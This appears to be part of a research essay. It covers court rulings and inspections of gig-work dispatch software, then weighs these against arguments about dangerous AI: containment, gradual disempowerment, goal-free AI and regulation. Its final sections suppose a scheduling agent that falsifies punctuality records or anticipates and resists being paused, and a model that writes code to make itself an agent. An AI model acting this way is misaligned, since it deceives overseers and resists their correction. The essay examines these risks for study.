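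Trials can reveal harm that an inquiry would miss. Nobody in Seattle could know how well they would have slept without the law, and no government would investigate one cashier's bad night's sleep. Researchers can detect a difference of 11 points only by comparing hundreds of people with a suitable group elsewhere. Trials also include the weeks in which nothing went wrong, which the case reports on airlines and ambulances mostly leave out.

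Field experiments are much less useful for studying rare disasters. The pilots' union at Southwest counted a major operational failure every 18 months on average. If such failures struck at random, a nine-month trial like Gap's would have about a 60% chance of including none, and a tight roster tested in that period would appear to save money with no downside.

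## Court rulings, inspections and reporting on gig-work dispatch

Gap and Peru's environmental agency let researchers test how they assigned work. Delivery and ride-hailing platforms seldom allow this, so much of what outsiders know about their software comes from judges, inspectors and journalists. Italian records are especially detailed because courts and regulators there have repeatedly made platforms account for their software since 2019.

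### From an order to a rider

Delivering one meal involves several programs. One forecasts how many riders the platform will need in each area and hour, and the platform opens that many places, called slots. Another scores the riders, and those with the best scores book first. When a customer orders, a third program predicts how long the cooking and the ride will take, and a dispatch program chooses which rider to offer the order to. At Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish platform Glovo, the dispatch program takes into account the rider's vehicle and position, the distances to the restaurant and on to the customer, and the rider's phone battery level.

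Of these programs, the dispatcher most resembles the scheduling optimizers at Lyft and DiDi. The score is only a weighted average, but on a platform that works through slots it can affect a rider's income more than the dispatcher does, because a rider with no slot gets no offers.

Three things may keep riders from learning how these programs treat them. The company may keep the rules secret, to protect its business or to stop riders from gaming them. The system may be too complicated for the company's own staff to explain. Or riders may have no right to an explanation, for example because their contract makes them self-employed and the law gives information only to employees. A court can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, but an order achieves much less if nobody at the company understands the system.

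### Deliveroo's Monday bookings

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book slots each Monday for the following week. Three unions in Bologna argued that the booking system discriminated against strikers. The order in their case, Tribunale di Bologna (2021), dated 31 December 2020, describes the system. The hours in this table come from one rider, Antonio Prisco, who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions.

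| Booking opened | Riders admitted | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best statistics | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | One or two, sometimes none |

Deliveroo based the statistics on two figures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a slot, did not cancel it, and failed to log in within the first 15 minutes. Participation measured how often the rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. The app used GPS to ensure that riders logged in only from inside the delivery area, so a rider who stayed at home because of a strike, an illness or a sick child lost points in the same way as one who had overslept.

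Deliveroo replied that strikers could log in and then refuse every order. The judge, Chiara Zompì, pointed out that they would then have to turn up at work to strike. Cancelling well in advance would not work either, because Deliveroo could replace them and the strike would have no effect.

Small changes in the statistics could greatly reduce a rider's work. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third, which by his own figures meant losing at least 11 hours a week. Deliveroo denied that late cancellations affected the statistics, but it warned riders on its website that they might, and its only witness eventually accepted that this was possible.

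Italian discrimination law also covers access to self-employed work, so the judge did not need to settle whether riders were employees. She treated union activity as a protected belief and found indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Claimants need only present facts that make discrimination plausible, and the company then has to disprove it. Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the statistics, and because it bore the burden of proof, the judge held this against it.

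Deliveroo also argued that its program did not collect, and was not meant to collect, riders' reasons for missing a slot. But its witness said that if an accident kept a rider off consecutive shifts, or if the website crashed, staff could use another program to simulate attendance and protect the rider's statistics. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could consider the reasons for an absence whenever it wanted, and had chosen not to do so for strikers or the sick.

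The judge condemned Deliveroo's booking system, but the ruling is often taken as a judgment on its dispatch algorithm, Frank. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021), a useful legal analysis, attributes the discrimination to "Frank's blindness" in its subtitle. Deliveroo told the court that Frank only assigned orders and had nothing to do with booking. A clerk could have applied the booking rules by hand. Software made it easy to apply them to every rider in Italy every week, but the case provides no evidence of harm from an optimizer.

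The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and to publish the ruling on its website and part of it in a national newspaper. It could not order the company to change the booking system, which Deliveroo had scrapped eight weeks earlier. The CGIL, the three unions' confederation, called the ruling "an epochal turning point" (Lomas, 2021, *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*).

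The unions did not identify any rider who had lost work by striking, and the law did not require them to. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared it would hurt their statistics. If that was true, the system may have weakened strikes without lowering many strikers' scores.

### Foodinho's excellence score

On 1 October 2022, Foodinho rider Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery. Two days later, the platform automatically emailed him that his account was deactivated. Foodinho blamed the message on human error. It said an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and had picked "other" as the reason because the menu had no entry for a death. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected this explanation because the system sent such a message after every change of status.

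The Garante opened an investigation into how Foodinho treated all its riders. Its decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes an "excellence score" that determined who could book slots first. The score covered a rider's last 28 days of activity, with more weight on recent days, and the formula varied by city. In Florence, the weights were 45% for the number of orders delivered, 33% for customers' ratings, 17% for work at the busiest times (usually dinner on Saturday and Sunday) and 5% for missed slots.

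Foodinho also rescaled each part of the score so that the lowest rider in a city got 0 and the highest got 5. If the raw figures in a city run from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.4 gets a score of 2. If the riders at the bottom leave and the lowest figure rises to 4.3, the same rider's score drops to 0.7, although the rider's work has not changed. As with Amazon's warehouse targets, a worker cannot tell in advance how much work will be enough.

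Foodinho's own data showed that some slots in Rome and Milan were full every day, so riders who booked late could not get them, although the company maintained that riders could choose their slots freely. A court in Palermo had already ruled in November 2023 that three parts of the score were discriminatory: orders delivered, busy hours and missed slots. For example, a rider who can work only two hours a day because of a disability or a small child will deliver fewer orders in 28 days of activity than one who works eight.

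### What the inspectors found

The inspections let the Garante compare Foodinho's statements with its databases. In its privacy notice, the company told riders that it did not create profiles of them or make automated decisions. The Garante found that it did both, in the excellence score and in the assignment of orders. Foodinho also told the inspectors that it never deactivated an account because a rider refused work. But its operators had recorded "reassignments", which are orders that a rider refuses or gives back, as a reason for disconnecting riders.

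Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people supervised the system. The experts had counted 198 manual changes to scores and slots across Italy in a week, which the Garante considered far too few for a workforce of thousands. Their finding that people made all the deactivations was more seriously flawed, because they had searched the database only for records that contained an operator's email address, which excluded every deactivation made by software.

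The inspectors also noticed the app exchanging a second score, called "rating", and Foodinho's representatives said they did not know what it meant. They later explained that it was part of a way of working Glovo used in other countries. Since 2021 the app had given every Italian rider the same value, 4.5, so the score was probably harmless, but Foodinho had been processing it for years without knowing. Glovo's parent company owned the software and supplied it to subsidiaries as a standard tool, so the people responsible for Italian riders did not fully understand the program that managed those riders.

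Riders had even less chance of understanding it. They could see how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down customers had given them, but not for which orders, so they could complain about their ratings in general but could hardly show that a particular one was unfair.

The decision also contains some of the few published figures on how often a platform cuts off its riders. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts and imposed 53,861 blocks, while about 36,500 riders made at least one delivery. Deactivation was usually permanent, but a block could end once the rider fixed the problem. The system imposed blocks automatically, for reasons such as an expired document, a missing medical check or holding too much of the customers' cash. Many blocks were probably justified, since a platform should not let people work without valid papers.

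Foodinho suspended its facial-recognition checks in July 2022 because the app sometimes closed by itself and the system recorded this as a failed check. The company acknowledged that the fault could have led to unjustified blocks, and it brought the checks back in 2023 after correcting it.

### Fines and appeals

The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR allows a company to use software alone to make important decisions about people if a contract with them requires it. The company must then let those people get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The Garante found that Foodinho had not provided these safeguards. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the Garante also ordered the company to prevent discriminatory uses of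 customers' ratings.

It was the second such decision. In June 2021 the authority had fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because the same safeguards were missing, according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*. The authority noted that the company had only partly disclosed how its algorithms worked. GRC World Forums reported that Foodinho also had to check the accuracy of the data it used, including estimated and actual delivery times. The authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million that summer. Deliveroo had not been open enough about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies*.

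The appeals help to explain why the first decision against Foodinho achieved so little. In 2022 a court in Milan annulled it because the fine was 7.29% of the company's turnover, above what the court believed was the legal maximum of 4%. Italy's highest court disagreed in September 2023, because the maximum is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher (Resta 2023, *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*). Foodinho's turnover was about €36 million, and 4% of that is about €1.4 million, so the limit was €20 million and the fine was well below it. The judges sent the case back to Milan more than two years after the original decision.

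By 2026 the dispute had turned to pay. In February a judge in Milan placed Foodinho under judicial control on suspicion of exploiting its workers, and in June the company asked him to lift the measure, according to Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano*. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo*, reports that Foodinho had offered to raise pay from €10 to €14 an hour. Prosecutors objected that an opaque algorithm decided how much time riders were paid for, and that it left out three hours in every ten on average. If they are right, the €14 rate would come to €9.80 for each hour worked.

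Sky TG24's *Glovo, pm Milano* (2026) adds that the prosecutors want Foodinho to hire the riders as employees. Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) reported that the prosecutors asked the judge at the end of August to reject the company's plan. This is the prosecution's side of an ongoing case, so the three-in-ten figure may prove wrong. If it is right, the choice of formula will have cancelled out a 40% rise that Foodinho could truthfully advertise.

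### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers have also used the GDPR to demand information. A group of drivers, most of them British, sued Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola in the Netherlands, where both had their European data operations. A lower court rejected many of their claims, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour.

Uber had closed the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud. It said that its staff had reviewed these decisions, but the court found that in some cases the review was little more than symbolic. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated, as the Garante later did with Foodinho's. It also ordered the companies to explain how software affected drivers' work and pay, including how Uber matched drivers with passengers and how Ola estimated the likelihood that a driver would commit fraud. The companies argued that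 disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court accepted that they could protect genuine secrets, but ruled that they still had to explain the main factors behind a decision.

Uber said it was disappointed and maintained that people had made the decisions and that the case concerned only a few drivers. In October 2023 another Dutch judge ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully with the earlier ruling. The drivers had standing because the GDPR protects anyone whose data a company handles, whatever their employment contract. Enforcing that right still took years of litigation and a union's support, and few drivers could manage such a case alone.

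### Delivery times in China

The Italian and Dutch cases mostly concern lost work, but the main complaint about delivery software in China is that it has made riders drive dangerously. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. It reported that the average delivery time across the industry had fallen by ten minutes in three years. Riders lost pay for late deliveries, and many told the magazine they could arrive on time only by speeding, running red lights or riding against traffic.

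Predicting delivery times from past deliveries can reinforce this behaviour. Suppose a trip takes 36 minutes at a lawful speed, the first month's limit is 36 minutes, and the platform sets each later limit at the previous month's average. If riders arrive two minutes early to be safe from penalties, the first month's average is 34 minutes, which becomes the second month's limit. By the fourth month the limit is 30 minutes, and nobody can meet it without breaking traffic laws. The program cannot detect this because it records arrival times but not traffic violations.

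This is a clearer case of a harmful proxy than anything in the Italian records. The program uses past delivery times to estimate how long a trip needs, and the penalties make that estimate less accurate. The size of the effect is uncertain, because delivery times also fall when a platform recruits more riders or groups orders more cleverly, and because the investigation relied mainly on interviews. The best-known accident figure comes from police in Shanghai, where a delivery rider was killed or injured every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. Without knowing how many riders there were or how far they rode, nobody can tell from this figure whether the time limits were to blame.

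Ele.me and Meituan both responded within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility and accepted that the people behind the system had to solve its problems. In July 2021, Chinese regulators told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders and to relax their time limits.

Meituan then disclosed that it calculated four time estimates for each delivery and gave the rider the longest. In the example, this would keep the limit from falling below 36 minutes, as long as at least one estimate was not based on rushed deliveries. In 2025 Meituan also promised that by the end of the year it would stop deducting pay for lateness. That removes one reason to speed, but riders who earn a fee for each delivery can still make more money by riding faster.

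### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, published in November 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It addresses all three reasons for opacity. Platforms must disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one counts, which limits secrecy. They must employ people with the competence and authority to overrule the software, and must evaluate its effects at least every two years. At larger platforms, workers' representatives can bring in an expert at the company's expense. Most of the rules on automated decisions also cover self-employed riders, so a platform cannot avoid those rules by calling its riders self-employed in their contracts.

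The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. A rider can demand written reasons and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules would help in cases like those in Amsterdam, though a company can still nominally comply by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The directive bars platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Tight delivery limits would be an obvious case, but this protection applies only to people with an employment relationship.

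Some countries already had parts of these rules. Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell workers' representatives how their algorithms affect working conditions. Since 2019, Italy has banned platforms from giving riders less work for refusing orders, and since 2022 it has required companies to disclose how fully automated systems work. Foodinho's record suggests such laws need active enforcement. The Garante found that the company's training slides described taking away riders' guaranteed slots if they refused every order in a slot. It also found that Foodinho's disclosures still left out required information after the company revised them.

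### From single cases to the whole industry

Legal records are good evidence of what a system did to particular people, because the company must answer under legal pressure and the other side can challenge its answers. Like the inquiries into airline collapses, they are much weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because unions and regulators choose cases that look bad. The Bologna ruling covers a rule that applied to all of Deliveroo's Italian riders, but does not show how many of them lost work because they were ill or on strike.

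In 2024 the OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 companies in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 90% of the American companies used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Among managers whose companies used these tools, 27% said they could not easily follow the software's logic and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for its decisions. So Foodinho's staff were probably not unusual in failing to understand their own system.

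But the survey's respondents were managers at ordinary employers, not gig workers, so it cannot show how often software treats a rider unfairly. A regulator with access to Foodinho's records could estimate this directly by drawing a few hundred of its 53,861 blocks at random and checking whether each rider's papers, cash balance or training really was out of order.

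## Whether the record supports a broader criterion of dangerous AI

None of the programs in these cases sought power, and some, such as Deliveroo's booking rules, did not search for a best plan. They still contributed to stranding passengers, cutting off riders and perhaps injuring warehouse workers. A broader criterion of danger would cover them. Carlsmith leaves them out because he thinks people can contain the harm from a system that doesn't seek power, and these cases can be used to test that argument.

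### The containment argument

Carlsmith starts from the difference between an accident and an opponent. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable system that seeks power would be working against the people who want to stop it, possibly with more intelligence than they have. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this, he notes, but they lack the intelligence. His argument about AI systems that do not seek power has three steps:

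1. Such a system can do harm only with the power it already has.
2. It will not try to keep that power when people move to stop it.
3. It is therefore hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

An ordinary disaster is too small to refute a claim about existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's example of high-impact power-seeking causes more than a trillion dollars of damage. Southwest paid its passengers over $600 million after its scheduling collapse, or about 0.06% of a trillion. But people have to notice, contain and correct small harms as well as large ones, so the record does show how well each of these steps works.

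The record supports the claim about existing power well. SkySolver could only propose crews for Southwest's flights, and its problems did not spread to other airlines. When IndiGo's rosters failed, its rivals kept flying. But the operator decides how much power a program has, and can increase it without changing the code. London's managers did so overnight when they took away the paper records and told allocators to use only the program's proposals. A program's power also grows with the number of copies in use. The faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted several American airlines on the same day, and a crew solver shared by many airlines could do the same if all its copies failed in the same kind of storm.

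No system in the record resisted human intervention. Southwest's staff cancelled two-thirds of the flights and matched crews by hand without interference from SkySolver. Amazon changed the share of workers it flagged as slow from 5% to 3% and back, and Deliveroo scrapped its booking system.

The conclusion is weaker, because correcting a harm requires someone who has the authority to do it and wants to. Airlines recovered within days, but Amazon's injury rate was still above the industry average in 2025, five years after its own staff warned that the pace of work might be hurting people. Managers could have slowed the work at any time, but they doubted the evidence or valued the productivity more. A judge in Washington state later found that the state had not proved the pace was hazardous.

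This can happen even when nobody doubts the evidence. Suppose a fast pace earns a company $10 million a year more than a slow one, but the extra injuries cost the company $4 million and the workers $9 million in pain and lost wages. The total harm of $13 million exceeds the gain, but the company keeps the fast pace because it pays only $4 million. It will slow down only if fines, lawsuits or a union shift more than $6 million of the workers' cost onto it.

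IndiGo's crisis included both kinds of harm. Cancelled flights cost the airline money, and it restored most of them within days. Pilot fatigue cost it much less, and the airline's recovery relied partly on an exemption from the new limits on night duty. The airline could overrule the software as easily to reduce fatigue as to restore flights.

None of this refutes Carlsmith's conclusion. Amazon's injuries did not grow without limit, and in an existential catastrophe the managers and shareholders would lose everything too, so they would have strong reason to help prevent it. That reply is convincing for a sudden, obvious danger, but less so for one that builds up slowly while experts dispute the cause, because the people who profit may not expect to be harmed. Carlsmith himself counts externalities, the harms that fall on people outside a decision, among the risk factors for deploying dangerous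 AI. Externalities can also delay the correction of a system that does not resist being corrected.

### Slow harm and dependence

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an AI catastrophe could build up gradually. She contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, many smaller disruptions from different AI systems weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

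Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and the loss of rights have been wearing down institutions for years. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. No AI system in the story could have caused the collapse alone.

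IndiGo's collapse followed the same pattern on a small scale. The airline ran tight rosters successfully for years, and then a shortage of less than 3% of its captains helped cause it to cancel most of a day's flights. But the damage did not spread beyond the company. SpiceJet had flights to spare, and IndiGo soon recovered. The record therefore supports Kasirzadeh's mechanism within one organization but offers little support for extending it to a whole civilization.

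Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But connections also bring help from outside, as they did for IndiGo's passengers. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early warnings. This does not really answer the objection, since monitoring helps only if somebody knows what to measure. She acknowledges that the models still have to be built and checked against data, and air travel would be a reasonable place to start. If tight planning is wearing down resilience, storms of the same strength should cause longer disruptions than they did ten years ago.

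*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason why people might fail to correct a slow harm. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour. Workers have received about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems replace workers, companies and states will need people less and have less reason to look after them. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, because companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

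This directly challenges Carlsmith's third step. People may notice the problem, but their means of correcting it are getting weaker. Companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and workers whom nobody needs cannot achieve much by striking. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The record includes a small case of a program that weakened one of these means. Deliveroo's booking system penalized strikers and may have discouraged strikes. Southwest's reliance on SkySolver is a small case of dependence.

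Neither example shows the main mechanism, in which AI replaces human workers. Scheduling optimizers manage those workers, and an airline with a perfect roster still needs pilots. IndiGo's crisis happened because it had too few pilots. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list logistics among the few choices that people had already delegated to algorithms by early 2025, and say that individual people's decisions still guide most of the economy.

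Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both leave out organized resistance. He reads them as describing feedback loops that only make things worse, so that society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account the government responds with more surveillance.

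The history of scheduling software mostly supports Jedlička's claim that people resist. Unions sued Deliveroo, Italy's data protection authority investigated Foodinho, American cities passed scheduling laws, and a magazine article led China's two largest delivery platforms to change their rules within days. The results were uneven. Seattle's law improved workers' sleep, but the first fine against Foodinho was still in the courts more than two years later. Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, and he does not claim that resistance will make AI safe.

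### Optimization and the people who direct it

The containment argument also assumes that a system without ambitions of its own will not serve anyone else's. A person who wants power could supply the planning and strategic awareness, so the AI would need only the skill. This might bring catastrophe sooner, since it requires less of the AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that someone could misuse even the deliberately passive AI system they propose, for example to design biological weapons or propaganda.

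Amazon's warehouses show the same division of work at a much lower level of capability. Managers chose the target, and the software applied it to hundreds of thousands of people at once. But the argument's danger criterion is advanced capability, which would not cover Amazon's software, because a program that counts scans is not better than the best humans at anything that brings great power. A crew solver beats any human at pairing crews, but this gives its owner a cheaper plan rather than great power.

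One can also reply that this is a different problem from Carlsmith's. He counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and companies, as human, so he would probably class a dictator with a hacking program as a human danger, not an AI one. The difference matters for the remedy because police, courts and export controls already deal with dangerous people who have powerful tools, whereas an AI system with its own harmful objectives is a technical problem that nobody has fully solved.

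Another criterion puts the danger in optimization itself. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical language model with no wants, memory or plans of its own. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again to write code for each idea, and then runs all the code.

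The model wrote the program because it was a very good answer to the question, not because the model wanted to become an agent. If the user runs the program, the copies of the model may improve it and coordinate with one another, until the whole system pursues paperclips in a way that no single copy did. Veedrac concludes that the danger lies in being extremely good at general tasks, and that an agent is only the most convenient way for that ability to affect the world.

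A commenter, Eli Tyre, gives perhaps the clearest version of the case. Human life depends on many conditions staying within narrow ranges, and pushing any one quantity to an extreme is likely to move some of the others out of range unless the objective protects them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies something similar about whatever an objective leaves out.

The criterion, though, has to combine strength of optimization with breadth. Strength alone would place a crew solver among the most dangerous programs in the world, since it can prove that no cheaper plan exists. Veedrac avoids this result by granting, in the comments, that optimization within a sufficiently restricted domain is safe. A standard method for solving equations is a strong optimizer and harms nobody. A crew solver has hardly any breadth, since it chooses only pairings.

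The strength of the optimization mattered less in these cases than the post suggests. Amazon's rate system and Foodinho's excellence score barely optimize anything. Air France's solver did less harm to punctuality after Baty and Parmentier added delay to its objective, although its search was just as strong. Strong optimization makes a bad objective more harmful, but several of the harms came from a bad objective with very little optimization.

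Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected Veedrac's separation of optimization from agency. He argued that in practice a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, so it is misleading to put all the cleverness into the plan and add agency only at the end. Southwest's experience supports his view to some extent, because a plan that was good overnight was useless by morning and the airline couldn't keep replanning as things changed.

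### AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from Veedrac's and propose to build powerful AI that is not an agent. They name three properties that a system needs in order to threaten human control:

- affordances, the range of actions that it can take in the world;
- goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else differs;
- intelligence, the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

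Each of the three properties is a matter of degree. A chess program is goal-directed because it ranks winning above losing. A program that only estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat is not goal-directed, but it would become so if its designers made it count one kind of mistake as twice as bad as the other. Bengio and colleagues claim that removing any one of the properties prevents most ways of losing control.

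The proposed system, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to estimate probabilities. It has no lasting goals and can only answer questions. Its makers would use it to speed up research and as a guardrail on other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was above a limit.

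An airline could use such a guardrail on its rosters. If the system estimated an 8% chance of more than a thousand cancellations in the next big storm, and the airline's limit was 5%, the planners would have to add slack and try again. This would help most where planners don't know how brittle their plan is, and less where they know and accept the risk. Amazon's Soteria team did similar work when it estimated how pace affected injuries, but senior managers turned down its main proposals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures are not enough without laws and social coordination.

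The programs in the record look safe when judged by the three properties. A crew solver has a goal, but it can take few actions and its intelligence is very narrow. Bengio and colleagues say that people may be able to operate narrow agents safely if the agents' limits make a loss of control unlikely enough. Amazon's rate system arguably has no goal at all, since it measures workers and lists the slowest. Yet if the pace of work was harmful, the system was part of the longest-lasting harm in the record. An AI system without goals may be a good safeguard against losing control of AI, but employers can still use it in ways that hurt people.

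Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then carrying out the answer. This is nearly the same step as running the paperclip program in Veedrac's story.

People may also come to depend on a system that only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person's reliance on an adviser as a quantity that changes over time. An adviser that optimizes something other than the person's interests may have to choose between giving the best answer now and building up reliance for later. The paper compares this with companies that first invest in winning customers and then profit because switching is difficult. The result is formal rather than empirical, but Southwest's shortage of schedulers is an example of such reliance when the adviser fails.

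### Counting actions and listing uses

A regulator may prefer a criterion that requires no judgment about goals or intelligence. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes counting how many actions a system takes in a row without human approval. Existing rules often rely on the amount of computation used in training. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami argues that this measure misses systems that gain much of their ability by reasoning at length after training. Actions are also easier to observe than their effects.

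Under the cautious basic rule, the regulator may allow sequences of T actions if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Osogami worries that thousands or millions of individually harmless actions could add up to something terrible when a system has optimized the whole sequence.

A dispatcher that assigns drivers every two seconds completes 43,200 rounds a day, so it would quickly reach any limit on the number of actions. A crew solver takes one action, handing over a plan. The solver is far safer by this measure, but its plan may set a month's work for thousands of people, while a bad match by the dispatcher delays somebody by a few minutes. Chan and colleagues' idea of directness of impact also leaves out how much each action affects people.

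A thermostat that switches every ten minutes takes over 50,000 unsupervised actions a year. Osogami's rule can exempt the thermostat because it accepts sequences of actions similar to ones that experience has shown to be safe. But experience is a poor guide to rare disasters. If each long run had a 1% chance of ending badly, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred runs in a row went well. Southwest's software, for example, had handled several storms before December 2022.

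The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by what people use them for. In its 2024 text, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include monitoring and evaluating workers, and allocating tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. They also include dispatching emergency services, so the law could cover a modern version of London's ambulance program. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

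This wording has the great advantage that nobody has to decide whether a program plans, seeks power or optimizes too hard, but it still leaves gaps. Crew pairing assigns flights to crews without considering who is in them, so it probably falls outside the rule on allocating tasks. Deliveroo's booking rules closely match the description because they gave riders priority based on their behaviour, but a simple ranking may not count as AI. The employment rules also protect workers, so they would not help a passenger stranded by a brittle roster.

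The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amending law adopted on 29 May 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. These are the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including those at work |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

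One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026.

Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too weak. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave more time to comply. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) fear that the same amendments leave workers without enough protection, because they removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the law on machinery.

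Ståhl and Romani give the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognize a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and it keeps no record that would explain why. This system does not seek power and plans nothing more complex than braking. A criterion based on agency would exclude it, even though one mistake could kill somebody.

### A general-purpose agent as scheduler

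None of the collapses, injuries or court cases in the record involved a general-purpose AI agent, a system that can take on many kinds of tasks and use other software to complete them. Such agents could do at least part of the scheduling and logistics work, since Osogami noted in 2025 that they could already write and run code, use outside tools, and formulate and solve optimization problems. The discussion that follows is therefore based on reasoning about a likely use rather than on reported harm.

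An airline might give an agent access to its crew records, email and crew solver, and ask it to keep flights punctual at the lowest cost. When a storm arrives, the agent can run the solver with different limits, write to reserve pilots and book hotels. This would have been useful at Southwest, where crews spent hours on hold. But if the airline measures punctuality from its own records, the agent could also record a late flight as on time, which no crew solver can do.

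An agent with access to the records has that option even if nobody thought of it. An agent that understands the company well could also work out that a manager is about to pause it and that the pause will cause more delays. It might not act on this, and a well-made agent should not act on it. But the first two steps of Carlsmith's argument are no longer safe assumptions. The agent may be able to gain power that it was not given, and nobody can rule out resistance just by reading a list of variables, as they can with a crew solver.

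The airline would probably keep the crew solver, since an agent would do better to use it than to imitate it. Carlsmith lists the benefits of specialization among the reasons an automated economy might rely on systems that do not plan with strategic awareness, and he expects many such systems to operate alongside ones that do. The solver would be no more dangerous than before, but it would be part of a larger system that might be, and a regulator who inspected only the solver would miss that change.

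### The criteria compared

The harms in the record suggest a criterion based on faults in the software, which was brittle, opaque or reliant on a bad proxy, and sometimes more than one of these. These faults are too common to be enough by themselves. A thermostat uses the temperature on one wall as a proxy for comfort, which is acceptable because anyone who feels cold can turn it up. The people harmed at Amazon and Foodinho could not adjust the software. A workable criterion would therefore cover a system with one of these faults only if many people depend on it and those it harms cannot correct it.

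The table applies this criterion and the others to the same five systems, and its entries are matters of judgment. The crew solver counts only wages and hotel nights, and the general-purpose agent has the access described above.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Crew solver | Warehouse rate system | Rider dispatcher | General-purpose agent | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | No | No | No | No | Possibly | Tests of how the system behaves when it could gain power |
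| Goals, actions and intelligence together | No | No | No | Weakly; its domain is narrow | Yes | Removing one of the three, or checking each action |
| Strong and broad optimization | No | No; strong but narrow | No; hardly optimizes | No; strong but narrow | Yes | Limits on what the system may search for |
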